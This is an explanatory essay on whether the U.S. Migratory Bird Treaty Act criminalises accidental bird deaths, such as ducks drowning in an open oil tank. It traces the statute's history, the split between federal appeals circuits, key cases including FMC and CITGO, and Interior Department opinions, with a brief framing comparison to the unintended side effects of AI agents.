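# Accidental bird deaths under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and the side effects of AI agents

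## What the Act forbids and why accidental deaths are in dispute

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 makes it a federal crime to kill most wild birds in the United States without federal permission. It implements a 1916 treaty between the United States and Great Britain, which was acting for Canada. The Act clearly covers a person who shoots a heron for its feathers, but courts and successive administrations have disagreed for decades about whether it also covers bird deaths caused by lawful work that has nothing to do with birds.

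Suppose an oil company stores waste oil in an open-topped tank. Ducks mistake the surface for a pond, land on it, and drown when the oil clogs their feathers. Nobody at the company wanted the ducks dead, and no rule about tanks required a cover, but a net over the top would have kept the birds out. Whether the company has committed a crime may depend on the state where the tank stands: the answer may be yes, no, or only if the company should have foreseen the deaths. Companies that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running software or controlling equipment) will face a similar question whenever a lawful task causes small harms that nobody intended.

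### The trade in meat and feathers

The Act was a response to commercial hunting. The Department of the Interior's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act Does Not Prohibit Incidental Take* (2017), a formal opinion by the department's lawyers, gives some figures for the scale of the hunting. Hunters shipped hundreds of thousands of dead birds, perhaps millions, from a single pigeon nesting ground, at fifteen to twenty-five cents a dozen. Others killed birds for hat plumes, and William Hornaday, director of the New York Zoological Society, estimated that the London market used the feathers of nearly 130,000 egrets in nine months. Plume hunters could wipe out a rookery of several hundred birds in two or three days. By the end of the nineteenth century, the passenger pigeon, the Carolina parakeet, the Labrador duck and a few other species were extinct or close to it.

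Congress tried twice to protect birds before it had a treaty. The Lacey Act of 1900 barred people from carrying illegally taken game across state lines, but the trade continued. The Weeks-McLean Law of 1913 let the Secretary of Agriculture set closed seasons for migratory birds across the whole country. The Supreme Court had declared in 1896 that the states owned the wild game within their borders, and in 1914 a federal court in Arkansas found that Congress had no power to regulate the shooting of migratory game inside a state. By 1917 three federal trial courts and two state supreme courts had ruled against the 1913 law. Senator Elihu Root had meanwhile suggested that if the government made a treaty about birds, Congress might have the power to pass a law carrying it out, even one it could not have passed without the treaty.

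The stated aim of the treaty of August 1916 was "saving from indiscriminate slaughter" migratory birds that were useful to people or harmless. Both countries agreed to set closed hunting seasons, ban the taking of nests and eggs, and protect certain named birds year-round for ten years. In 1918 Congress passed the Act to carry out these promises, with a maximum penalty of a $500 fine and six months in jail. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1920. Congress later extended the Act to cover treaties with Mexico, Japan and the Soviet Union.

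Everyone in this history was pursuing birds deliberately, which helps the argument that the Act covers only hunters and trappers. Interior's lawyers recounted the history as grounds for their opinion that accidental deaths fall outside the Act. But the Soviet treaty, signed in 1976, also covered the disturbance of nesting colonies and called for habitat protection, neither of which is hunting. Tsang and Ward, two attorneys at the research service that advises Congress, concluded in *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)* (2022) that the Act's legislative history supports differing interpretations, so the tank's owner cannot escape liability on the history alone.

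### The words of the statute

Section 703 of title 16 of the U.S. Code, as printed in *Migratory Bird Treaty* (2017), makes it illegal to "pursue, hunt, take, capture, kill" a migratory bird, or to try to take, capture or kill one. The ban applies all year round and to anyone who does these things "by any means or in any manner". The prohibition also covers possession, sale, shipment and export, and it extends to nests, eggs and any part of a bird. It makes an exception for acts "permitted by regulations". Nothing in the prohibition limits it to people who act knowingly or on purpose.

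In the 1918 text, "by any means whatever" was next to the words about carrying birds, and "at any time or in any manner" came after the list of forbidden acts. When Congress rewrote the section in 1936 to fit the Mexican treaty, it moved both phrases to the front, before "take" and "kill". But it also added "pursue", which sounds like hunting.

The Act covers some birds that do not migrate. A native species qualifies if it belongs to a family that one of the treaties protects, so the bushtit is on the list although it stays in the same area all year. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the Interior agency that administers the Act, lists 1,106 species in *General Provisions; Revised List of Migratory Birds* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. The list generally excludes species that people introduced to the country, as well as native families that the treaties left out, such as grouse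 and turkeys. The Act may therefore apply if a mallard drowns in the tank, but not if a house sparrow does.

Killing a protected bird can be lawful if the government allows it. Section 704 directs the Secretary of the Interior to decide when, and how far, hunting and other taking are compatible with the treaties, and to write regulations accordingly. These regulations set duck seasons and allow permits for scientific collecting, taxidermy, falconry, caring for injured birds and controlling birds that damage crops. The Service also has a special purpose permit for activities outside the usual categories, but an applicant must show a benefit to the birds, an important research reason, human concern for individual birds or some "other compelling justification". Storing waste oil does not easily meet any of these conditions.

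Congress has dealt with accidental or unavoidable deaths in a few activities, one at a time. In 2002 it exempted the armed forces when birds die in training or other preparation for combat. In 2015 it authorised the taking of nesting swallows on bridges in bad repair between April and August, provided the builder estimated the number of birds beforehand and reported the number afterwards. No general permit for accidental deaths exists. The Fish and Wildlife Service had issued a notice as a first formal step towards one but withdrew it in April 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Changes in Migratory Bird Treaty Act Protections* (2025). If the Act does cover the drowned ducks, the tank's owner has no ordinary licence to apply for and must either keep every bird out or count on prosecutors not to bring charges.

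Under section 707, any "person, association, partnership, or corporation" that violates the Act commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $15,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The crime becomes a felony, with a maximum prison term of two years, if someone knowingly takes a bird in order to sell it or knowingly sells one. The maximum felony fine is only $2,000 because Congress raised the misdemeanour maximum from $500 in 1998 but left the felony fine unchanged. Later editions of the U.S. Code keep the $15,000 maximum for misdemeanours.

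The tank's owner has sold no birds, so the relevant offence is the misdemeanour. Interior's lawyers wrote in 2017 that the penalty applies to each bird. By that count, the company could face fines of $600,000 for forty dead ducks. But the lawyers were arguing that liability for accidents would be oppressive, so they had a reason to choose the most alarming count, and a court need not follow it.

Only the federal government can prosecute violations of the Act. Tsang and Ward point out that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, unlike the Endangered Species Act, has no provision letting any person sue to enforce it. Private groups have used a different statute to challenge federal agencies over birds, but a birdwatcher who finds the ducks in the company's tank cannot sue the company under the Act. This is why Interior's view of accidental deaths carries so much weight in practice.

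### What counts as taking a bird

In ordinary legal usage, to take a wild animal is to kill it, capture it or otherwise get hold of it. The Act does not define "take", "hunt", "capture" or "kill". A Fish and Wildlife Service regulation, 50 C.F.R. 10.12, defines "take" as "to pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect", or to attempt any of these.

Most of the words in the regulation's definition of "take" describe a person with a gun or a net. The company did not pursue, hunt, shoot or collect any ducks. But "wound" and "kill" can also describe a tank of oil, in the way that an icy road kills drivers, and "trap" might. The regulation therefore leaves the problem about where the statute left it, because it defines "take" partly by the word "kill" and does not define "kill".

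Deaths like those of the ducks are called incidental take, which Interior's 2017 opinion defines as take that results from an activity but is not the purpose of that activity. The company runs the tank to store oil, so the deaths are incidental even if it knows that ducks die there every spring. They would not be incidental if the owner had left the tank open to get rid of the ducks.

Criminal lawyers also distinguish the conduct an offence forbids, called the prohibited act or *actus reus*, from the intent, knowledge or carelessness it requires, called the mental element or *mens rea*. For the tank, the prohibited act is hard to identify. It might be running the tank, leaving it uncovered, or killing ducks, and a company that has plainly done the first two may still deny the third. The mental element would depend on whether the owner meant the ducks to die, knew they were dying, or ought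 to have checked.

A strict liability offence requires no proof of a mental element for at least one of its parts. Courts generally treat the Act's misdemeanour this way where the defendant acted directly on a bird, so a hunter who shoots a protected bird is guilty even if he honestly mistook it for a legal one. If the same rule applies to the tank, the owner can't defend himself by proving that he didn't know there were ducks in it.

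Courts disagree about whether the owner is guilty. Under strict liability, it doesn't matter what the defendant was thinking, but he must still have done what the Act forbids. One judge can read "kill" as causing a bird's death in any way, so a drowned duck is enough. Another can agree that the misdemeanour needs no guilty mind and still hold that "kill", in a list with "hunt" and "capture", means something a person does to a bird, which covers the mistaken hunter but not the oil company.

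### Where the tank stands

Most federal appeals courts cover a single region, called a circuit, and the court itself is loosely called a circuit too. A circuit's ruling on what a federal statute means binds the federal trial courts below it and no others. When two circuits interpret the same statute differently, which lawyers call a circuit split, the same conduct can be a crime in one state and legal in the next until the Supreme Court or Congress resolves the disagreement. Neither has done so for accidental bird deaths.

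There are three competing readings of the Act. Under the broad reading, the Act forbids any unpermitted killing of a protected bird, whatever the purpose of the activity. Lawyers usually attribute this reading to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Under the narrow reading, the Act forbids only acts directed at birds, such as hunting and trapping. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is the clearest supporter of this reading. Under the foreseeability reading, the Act forbids incidental killing only where the deaths were a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, Colorado, Kansas and other states of the interior West, takes this position.

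The company would probably be guilty in New York if even one duck drowned, and not guilty in Texas no matter how many did. In Oklahoma, a court would ask what the company could reasonably have expected. It would be much easier to prosecute the company for ducks that died after an employee had found dead birds in the tank than for the first duck to land there.

The Eighth and Ninth Circuits are harder to place. In 2022 Tsang and Ward grouped them with the Fifth, and put the Second and Tenth together on the other side. The revised edition of their report, the Congressional Research Service's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)* (2025), more carefully separates the Tenth Circuit from the Second because of the foreseeability requirement. It also describes the Eighth as having only suggested that the Act is limited to direct actions, and the Ninth as having held only that the Act does not cover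 habitat destruction. The newer description is more useful for the tank example, because felling the trees where birds nest is much further from killing them than drowning them in a company's tank. A company in California could not rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a company in Texas can rely on the Fifth's.

A prosecution also needs a government willing to bring it, and the Interior Department has reversed its position more than once. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2025) reports that the department has returned to its 2017 opinion, which would clear the tank's owner, while signalling that it intends to use the Act against wind projects. *Lawmakers peck at big hole in 1918 migratory bird law* (Doyle, 2026) describes a House hearing that March at which members of both parties wanted Congress to clarify the law.

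## The case for covering every killing

Supporters of the broad reading give the verb "kill" its ordinary meaning, so a company whose oil tank drowns a duck has killed it. The fullest official defence of this view is the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Incidental Take Prohibited Under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2017), or M-37041. It is an M-Opinion, a formal opinion by the department's chief lawyer, the Solicitor, that binds the department but not the courts. The Solicitor issued it on 10 January 2017, ten days before the Obama administration ended. Late that year, under a new president, the department replaced it with an opinion that the Act does not prohibit accidental killings.

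### What "kill" means in a list of verbs

The Solicitor cited a 1915 dictionary that defined "kill" as to deprive of life "in any manner and by any means", and the Act's prohibition uses almost the same phrase. The Solicitor also pointed out that the treaties protect hundreds of species that nobody hunts, so a law aimed only at hunters would be an odd way to carry them out. Judge MacBride had relied on the same fact about songbirds in *United States v. Corbin Farm Service* (1978), a federal case in California about poisoned ducks. He accepted that Congress was mainly worried about hunting, but did not think this showed that hunting was its only concern.

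The obvious objection is that in a list with "pursue", "hunt" and "capture", "kill" might refer only to how a hunt usually ends. The judges raised this doubt in the main authority for the broad reading, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. FMC Corporation* (1978). In a footnote, they asked whether Congress mentioned killing only as "the usual result of pursuing, hunting or capturing". They upheld the conviction without answering the question.

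The Solicitor replied that courts avoid interpretations that make a word in a statute redundant. But "kill" would not be redundant under the narrow reading, because it would still cover people who kill birds on purpose without hunting them, such as someone who puts out poisoned grain to get rid of crows.

The phrase "by any means or in any manner" is better evidence for the broad reading, but opponents have an explanation for it too. In *Mahler v. U.S. Forest Service*, a 1996 case about logging, a federal judge in Indiana decided that Congress used the phrase to make sure the Act covered every method of hunting or capturing birds. The judge still admitted that the case for covering accidental deaths "draws substantial support from the statutory language". The Solicitor's answer to the narrower reading was that Congress wrote "any" and put no limit on it.

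In a 2015 case about birds that died in a refinery's open tank, the Fifth Circuit held that to "take" a wild animal means to bring it under human control, which nobody does by accident. The Solicitor replied first that the court's authorities showed that gaining control of an animal counts as taking it, but only one showed that nothing else does, and that was a dissenting opinion that cited no authority on the point. The second reply was that even if the court was right about "take", the Act also forbids killing. Because part of the indictment mentioned only taking, the Fifth Circuit treated "take" as the only word at issue and dealt with "kill" in a footnote that its decision did not depend on. Only the second reply matters for the tank, since a prosecutor there could charge the company with killing ducks.

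### A crime with no mental element

The Act does not mention intent, and from 1939 onwards most courts did not require proof of it in cases about baiting. Baiting means scattering grain to attract birds to a field where people will shoot them. In *United States v. Jarman* (1974), which MacBride discussed in *Corbin Farm*, somebody had ploughed the bait into the ground before the defendants arrived to hunt. The court held that the government did not have to prove they knew about the bait.

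The *Corbin Farm* defendants objected that those hunters had at least meant to kill birds. MacBride answered with the concept of a public welfare offence, a regulatory crime for which courts do not require intent. The Supreme Court had explained in 1952 that a person accused of such an offence can usually prevent the harm with no more care than society might reasonably expect. The penalties are also commonly small, and a conviction does little damage to a person's reputation.

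The Solicitor found more support in what Congress did later. In 1986 it required knowledge for the felony and left the misdemeanour unchanged. In 1998 it changed the baiting rule to require prosecutors to show at least negligence, and the Senate committee explained that offences under the Act had been strict liability crimes since 1918. In 2002 Congress exempted the armed forces but expressly withheld the exemption from "the operation of industrial activities". The armed forces would not have needed an exemption if the Act had never covered accidental deaths.

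A Congress in 2002 cannot say with authority what a Congress in 1918 meant, which weakens this argument. The Solicitor conceded that courts often give such later views little weight, but argued that they take enacted laws more seriously than a committee's remarks. The 2002 exemption is the most useful of the three amendments, because the other two concern what a defendant must know, and a law that applied only to hunters could also omit any requirement to prove a mental state. But Congress passed the exemption after a court had stopped military training because it killed birds, and it may have wanted to remove a legal risk without deciding whether the court was right.

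### The pond at Middleport

FMC Corporation made pesticides, including the insecticide carbofuran, at a plant in Middleport, New York, and stored the waste water in a ten-acre pond. Workers washed down the area where FMC made carbofuran, and the water drained into a sump where chemical treatment was supposed to break the carbofuran down before it reached the pond. Carbofuran is dangerous to people, and in early 1975 the company began washing more often to protect its workers. The water then passed through the sump too quickly for the treatment to work, and carbofuran went into the pond.

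Dead birds began to appear in April. FMC floated pieces of styrofoam on the water to frighten birds away, but these may have acted as decoys. It also used loud cannons, which disturbed the neighbours at night, and in June it hired guards, some of whom fell asleep. Tests found about 75 parts per million of carbofuran in the pond, roughly 200 times the level at which birds run a significant risk of dying. The company did not work out that the sump had failed until the end of June.

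The government charged FMC with 36 counts of killing migratory birds, most of them for a single bird. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict even if the deaths were accidental, and that the company's efforts to prevent them were no defence. The jury convicted on 18 counts and acquitted on the other 18, for reasons the appeal judges could not work out. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Pesticide Plant Fined for Migratory Bird Violations* (1977), the 18 counts covered 23 birds. Agents had found 92 dead birds, and the Service estimated that thousands died during that spring's migration.

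The judge fined FMC $100 a count and then cancelled all but $500 of the total. The appeal judges called this "baffling" too. According to the Service's announcement, the judge reduced the fine because FMC had spent more than $4 million fixing the problem.

FMC argued on appeal that a hunter who doesn't know about the bait at least means to pull the trigger, whereas the company had done nothing to the birds. The Second Circuit replied that a failure to act can be a crime when the law imposes a duty. It cited a case in which the Supreme Court held the president of a national food chain criminally responsible because rodents got into a warehouse. The court said FMC had also acted, by choosing to manufacture a pesticide it knew was highly toxic, and had then failed to keep it out of the pond.

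The judges compared this to the civil damages rule for abnormally dangerous activities. The rule grew out of an English case of the 1860s, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir leaked through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. Someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land for his own purposes must pay if it escapes and does damage. The modern American version covers activities such as blasting and crop dusting. It makes a person liable even if he took the utmost care, but only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

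This comparison is the least convincing part of the opinion. The rule in *Rylands* decides who pays for damage, but FMC was facing a criminal conviction. The carbofuran also never left FMC's land, since the birds came to it. The court acknowledged this difference but said the principle was the same.

The comparison also makes the ruling narrower than it is reputed to be. The court gave several reasons: the statute includes no mental element, the fines were small, protecting birds is an important public policy, and FMC had made a highly toxic chemical and let it reach the birds. It added that its decision did not make every bird's death a crime. An electricity company whose wires kill a hawk could fairly say that the reason about the toxic chemical does not apply to it. The owner of the oil tank could try the same argument, although waste oil that drowns ducks is more like FMC's pond than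 a power line is.

### Cars, windows and where liability stops

The trial judge in *FMC* worried about how far liability would extend, since jet aircraft and the windows of tall buildings also kill birds. On appeal, the government argued that the prohibition on killing was "without limitation". The Second Circuit rejected that position, because making criminals of people whose cars, aircraft or picture windows kill birds "would offend reason and common sense". But it added that courts could impose a small fine for an innocent technical violation, and that such situations could be left to the discretion of prosecutors and courts.

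These are two different answers, because a prosecutor can overlook a violation only if the Act covers windows. If it does, every homeowner with a picture window depends on the government choosing not to prosecute, and the court offered no rule to protect them.

In *Corbin Farm*, MacBride came closer to stating a rule. One defendant claimed that the government's theory would make a judge guilty if he hit a duck while driving. MacBride replied that the driver is not reasonably in a position to prevent the death, whereas a person spraying a field might be able to foresee the danger and avoid it. He also said that it would be "a very different question" if the defendants had used reasonable care or had been powerless to prevent what happened. He left that question for the trial, so even this founding case for the broad reading may leave room for a defence of reasonable care.

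The Solicitor's 2017 opinion relied on proximate cause, a legal test of whether an act is closely enough connected to its result. Under this test, cutting down a tree with a nest in it could violate the Act, but cutting down a forest would not, even if birds later starved for lack of habitat. The Solicitor treated purpose as a separate question, because a death can be both accidental and direct, as when a duck lands in oil.

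This also responded to the *Mahler* judge, who had complained that he could see no meaningful limit on a law that covered accidents and that it might stop most logging. The Solicitor added that the Fish and Wildlife Service had generally prosecuted companies for recurring hazards only after warning the industry and helping it look for solutions. A later administration need not follow that practice. Even the judge in *United States v. Moon Lake Electric Association* (1999), who ruled for the government over birds killed by power lines, agreed that courts should not rely on prosecutors to limit a statute's reach.

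The legal scholar Kalyani Robbins would instead apply pure strict liability in industrial cases, so that a company's guilt would not depend on its state of mind. The best support in the cases is the Second Circuit's remark, quoted from a textbook on civil liability, that an enterprise with unusual hazards "must pay its way". A company profits from its plant and can inspect it, whereas a driver who hits a bird has no comparable way to prevent the death. Another, practical argument is that if guilt depends on what the company knew, a manager may prefer not to check the tank.

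Covering every killing can be unfair to a company that had no reason to expect any deaths. In *United States v. Rollins* (1989), a federal court in Idaho agreed that the Act imposes strict liability, but held that it was unconstitutionally vague as applied to a man who had sprayed pesticide with due care and had no reason to think it threatened birds. MacBride had written that anyone who deals with pesticides is on notice to be careful, but that does not answer the objection in Rollins's case, because he was careful.

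### A thousand ducks and one offence

The *Corbin Farm* case began when a pilot, Frank Michaud, sprayed Patrick Feeney's alfalfa field in California with the insecticide Furadan. The label warned users not to apply it to fields where waterfowl "are known to repeatedly feed". Prosecutors said a witness had seen many birds in the field the day before, and a national wildlife refuge was less than three miles away. The spraying allegedly killed more than 1,000 American wigeon, a kind of duck, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Corbin Farm Service* (1978). The government selected ten of the birds and brought one charge for each against Michaud, Feeney and John Harris, who had advised on the pesticide.

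The government argued that a person who kills many birds should face a heavier penalty than a person who kills one. MacBride found this appealing but did not think Congress had said so. The Act forbids killing "any migratory bird", and "any" can refer to one bird or a thousand. The Supreme Court had ruled on a similar problem in 1955, in the case of a man who took two women across a state line in a single trip. Prosecutors had charged him twice under a law against transporting women for immoral purposes. The Court held that if Congress has not clearly fixed the punishment, courts should not turn "a single transaction into multiple offenses".

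MacBride also found support in the history of the felony provision, which Congress added in 1960. A Senate committee had complained that a person who shot one duck over the limit faced the same penalties as someone who slaughtered birds for a living. This complaint would have made little sense if each dead bird were a separate crime, because the commercial hunter would already have faced hundreds of charges. MacBride dismissed nine of the ten counts.

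The Ninth Circuit affirmed in July 1978 and adopted MacBride's opinion on the number of counts, the only issue before it. His rulings that the Act covers poisoning and that the government need not prove intent therefore have only the authority of a trial court, though lawyers often cite the case together with the appeal.

If the oil company's forty dead ducks counted as a single offence, the fine would be at most $15,000, instead of the $600,000 that Interior's later count would allow. But the ducks might drown over several months, unlike birds killed by a single spraying of a field, and a prosecutor could argue that each day was a new event. In *FMC*, the prosecutors grouped the dead birds by species and by the day they were found, and the Second Circuit did not rule on whether that was right.

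The broad reading is easier to defend if the number of counts is limited, since both courts decided not to require intent partly because the penalties were light. The maximum fine was then $500, a thirtieth of what it is now. The Second Circuit calculated that an FMC officer could in theory have faced 18 years in prison on 36 counts, although it called this argument absurd.

### The treaties and the government's practice

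The Solicitor admitted that none of the bird treaties specifically mentions accidental deaths. But when the United States and Canada revised theirs in 1995, each agreed to look for ways to prevent damage to birds and their environments, "including damage from pollution". In a 2008 diplomatic note to the State Department, Canada wrote that both countries understood the treaty to allow a government to authorise accidental killing if the company followed approved conservation measures. The same year, a court in New Brunswick rejected a narrow interpretation of "take" in the treaty.

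A government could keep a promise to look for ways to prevent pollution by using ordinary pollution laws, without prosecuting polluters for dead birds. The Solicitor responded that Congress had added each new treaty to the Act without adding any prohibitions, so it must have thought the existing ones were broad enough. This is a reasonable inference, but Congress may not have considered the question.

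The Solicitor also relied on the government's own conduct. Since at least the early 1970s, it had prosecuted companies over hazards such as oil pits and pesticides. The Fish and Wildlife Service had also issued federal agencies four permits for accidental killing, which the agencies would not have needed if such killing were already legal. Two permits were for eradicating rats on islands, one was for removing foxes from an Alaskan island, and one was for seabirds caught by swordfish boats near Hawaii.

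In 2017 the Solicitor could also argue that courts should defer to the department's interpretation if they found the Act ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so the record of prosecutions and permits now matters only to the extent that it persuades a judge.

### The New York ruling of 2020

Environmental groups and eight states sued over the opinion that replaced the Solicitor's. That opinion limited the Act to actions that "have as their purpose the taking or killing of migratory birds", as quoted in Locke Lord's *Trump Administration’s MBTA M-Opinion Vacated* (2020). In August 2020 Judge Valerie Caproni of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York vacated it, cancelling its legal effect. She opened her decision, *Natural Res. Defense v. U.S. Dep't of the Interior* (2020), by remarking that killing a mockingbird is a crime as well as a sin.

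She reasoned mainly from the Act's text. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2020), a summary of the ruling, reports that she found nothing in the Act to suggest that an activity must be aimed at birds, or that only intentional killing counts. The National Parks Traveler's *Judge Rejects Interior's Weakening Of Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2020) also quotes her calling the department's opinion "riddled with ambiguities", which the Service's "incoherent guidance" had made more obvious. The opinion also contradicted the department's long-standing position and enforcement record.

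A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the Act does not mention accidents either, so the absence of any reference to intent proves little. The judge in *Mahler* made much the same point when he looked for an express sign that Congress meant to cover unintended deaths and found none. Supporters of the broad reading find that sign in the phrase "by any means or in any manner." The two sides therefore disagree about whether the phrase widens the verb "kill" or only lists the ways a hunter might do it.

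The groups sued in a favourable court, since Caproni sits in New York, where *FMC* is binding. Her decision does not bind judges elsewhere, and no appeals court reviewed it because the Biden administration withdrew the government's appeal in February 2021 (Phillis, 2021, *Feds Drop 2nd Circ. Challenge Of Migratory Bird Protections*).

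## The case for covering only acts aimed at birds

Supporters of the narrow reading can accept that the oil in the company's tank killed the ducks. They argue that the company still didn't violate the Act, because the Act forbids only things that people do to birds, such as shooting or netting them, and storing oil is not something done to birds. The argument reached the federal appeals courts in two logging cases, and in 2015 the Fifth Circuit accepted it in a case about oil tanks. The Interior Department then based its December 2017 opinion, M-37050, on the same argument, and Judge Caproni later vacated that opinion.

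### Two cases about logging

In 1989 the Seattle Audubon Society sued the U.S. Forest Service over its plans for the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. The suit succeeded under a forest planning law, and a judge in Seattle barred timber sales in the owl's habitat until the Forest Service had better standards for keeping the species alive. The plaintiffs also claimed that the logging violated the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. Trial judges in Seattle and Portland rejected that claim, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with them in *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans* (1991).

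In M-37050, the Department of the Interior quoted the main passages of the ruling. The judges thought the regulation's definition of "take" described "physical conduct of the sort engaged in by hunters and poachers". They contrasted it with the Endangered Species Act, in which Congress had defined "take" to include "harm". Cutting down the forest harmed the owls, so it could violate the Endangered Species Act, but it did not "take" them under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

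The ruling does not decide whether the Act covers direct industrial killing. The judges knew that other courts had applied the Act to "direct, though unintended, bird poisoning from toxic substances", but set those cases aside as irrelevant to the loss of habitat. M-37050 acknowledges that they left the question open. In a California case against an oil company, the defense could quote the line about hunters and poachers, and the prosecutor could quote the passage about poisoning.

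The second case came from Arkansas, where the Newton County Wildlife Association objected to four timber sales in the Ozark National Forest. It argued that the logging would kill nesting birds, so the Forest Service needed a permit from the Fish and Wildlife Service. In *Newton County Wildlife Association v. United States Forest Service* (1997), the Eighth Circuit said that this would stretch the Act "far beyond the bounds of reason". The court applied the Ninth Circuit's phrase about hunters and poachers to "kill" as well as "take".

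Their second reason was that the Act's penalties fall on a "person, association, partnership, or corporation", and a federal agency is none of these. Waxman, Schiffer and colleagues, in *Newton v. U.S*, the government's January 1998 brief to the Supreme Court, defended only this second reason. In a footnote, they noted that the government had told the Eighth Circuit that the Act was not limited to hunting and covered logging by private companies. The Forest Service had won partly on reasoning that its own lawyers rejected, so the weight that reasoning deserves is open to argument.

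In 2012, a federal court in North Dakota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, treated the logging decision as controlling. In *United States v. Brigham Oil & Gas*, several birds had died after touching the contents of a reserve pit, an open pit that holds drilling waste, and the judge held that the company had committed no crime. A waste pit is much closer than a timber sale to a tank full of drowned ducks, so at least one trial court has already made the extension that the Ninth Circuit avoided.

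### The tanks at Corpus Christi

CITGO Petroleum ran a refinery at Corpus Christi, Texas. Its waste water went through two separators, which removed about 70 percent of the oil that could be separated, and then into two holding tanks that evened out the flow. The separators had roofs, but the tanks, each 240 feet across and 30 feet tall, did not. Texas inspectors made a surprise visit in March 2002 and found 130,000 barrels of oil floating in the tanks.

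The court listed 35 birds that had died in the oil, including five white pelicans, four cormorants and twenty "(regular old) Ducks". According to *Take Two*, a critical note on the case (Graf, 2017), workers reported the deaths to a supervisor, but the tanks stayed uncovered, and the workers later had to clean them with vacuum equipment that kept clogging with bird bones.

A jury convicted CITGO on two counts under the Clean Air Act for running the tanks without roofs. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, then convicted the company on three of five counts of taking migratory birds. He fined it $2 million for the air pollution and $15,000 for each bird count. The Fifth Circuit reversed all five convictions in *United States of America v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (2015). The air pollution counts failed because the rule requiring roofs applied to separators, not holding tanks.

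On the bird counts, Judge Edith Jones began with what "take" meant to lawyers in 1918. When Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in the common law (the law that judges develop case by case), courts presume that it adopts that meaning. Jones wrote that to take wild animals is to "reduce those animals, by killing or capturing, to human control". Nobody does that by accident or by failing to act. The government pointed out that a 1920 dictionary gave the word many other senses, but Jones thought this didn't matter because "take" was a term of art when applied to wildlife.

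She found the definition in Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in a 1995 case about the Endangered Species Act. She defended using it by arguing that the majority in that case had not disputed his account of the old meaning, and had ruled against him because Congress gave the word a broader meaning in the newer law. The Interior Department's lawyers later added older authorities. The Digest of Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, says that wild animals "belong to those who take them", and the English jurist William Blackstone wrote of a landowner's privilege of "hunting, taking and killing" game.

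These texts do show that "take" had a hunter's sense long before 1918. But they deal with who owns a wild animal, for which capture is a natural test, rather than who is to blame for its death. Blackstone also lists taking and killing separately, which is a problem for the argument that "kill" in the Act means no more than "take".

Jones next compared the Act with two wildlife laws from the 1970s. The Endangered Species Act defines "take" to include both "harass" and "harm", and the Marine Mammal Protection Act includes "harass". Regulations under both laws extend "harass" to negligent acts. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act contains neither word, and Congress did not change "take" when it amended the Act in 1974, the year after it passed the Endangered Species Act. This shows that Congress in the 1970s knew how to cover accidental harm. It is weaker evidence of what Congress meant when it chose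 the Act's verbs in 1918, just as the amendments of 1986 and later are weak evidence for the broad reading.

Jones read "by any means or in any manner" much as the judge in *Mahler* did. She took the phrase to cover different ways of hunting, such as with a bow or a rifle, without changing what counts as hunting. She also thought strict liability didn't help the government, because the government still had to prove the forbidden act.

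She said the argument from the 2002 exemption for the armed forces "makes no sense", because a single narrow exception cannot have hugely expanded the law. That answers a claim that Congress widened the Act in 2002. The better argument is that Congress thought the Act already covered accidental deaths. Her reply was that the courts were by then divided on the question.

The trial judge had relied partly on the fact that the tanks were illegal in other ways. Jones replied that nothing in the Act makes a bird's death a crime just because the killer was breaking some other law. Texas does require oil operators to screen, net or cover large open-top tanks to protect birds, but nobody had charged CITGO under that rule. The rule gives the narrow reading some support, because it shows that a government can require nets over tanks directly, though such a rule protects birds only if someone enforces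 it.

Finally, Jones wrote that if the Act covers every foreseeable death, the owners of cars, cats and even church steeples are breaking it. She quoted government estimates that windows kill between 97 million and 976 million birds a year and that cats kill 39 million in Wisconsin alone.

The narrow reading also has a drawback, which the facts of this case show clearly. According to Graf, the trial judge found that CITGO had known for years that birds were getting trapped and had done nothing. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, that knowledge is irrelevant because the company did not aim any act at the birds. The law firm Steptoe (2015) noted that the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, although the ruling deepened the split between the circuits.

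### The word the charge left out

Jones discussed "kill" only in a footnote because, as the Obama-era Solicitor stressed, the indictment accused CITGO only of taking birds. She gave three reasons to think that "kill", like "take", covers only intentional acts aimed at birds. First, the Second Circuit had wondered in *FMC* whether "kill" merely named the usual result of hunting. Second, a related law of 1929, the Migratory Bird Conservation Act, includes "kill" in its definition of "take". Third, the Supreme Court's majority had said in the 1995 case that a similar list of verbs, including "kill", generally refers to deliberate actions.

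The Supreme Court's remark is the strongest of these arguments because it came from a majority and concerned almost the same words. The 1929 definition proves little, since a law can treat killing as a kind of taking without requiring every killing to be deliberate. The Fifth Circuit has not ruled on whether a Texas company "kills" ducks under the Act when they drown in its tank. A prosecutor could still bring that charge, though the footnote suggests it would probably fail.

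The Interior Department's lawyers wanted one rule for all the Act's verbs, which are "pursue, hunt, take, capture, kill". In M-37050 they relied on *noscitur a sociis*, the principle that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. A 1934 dictionary defined pursuing as following something in order to overtake it, hunting as searching for game in order to catch or kill it, and capturing as seizing something by force or skill. All three are deliberate acts. The lawyers conceded that "take" and "kill" can describe passive conduct in some contexts, but said that the other three verbs supply the context here.

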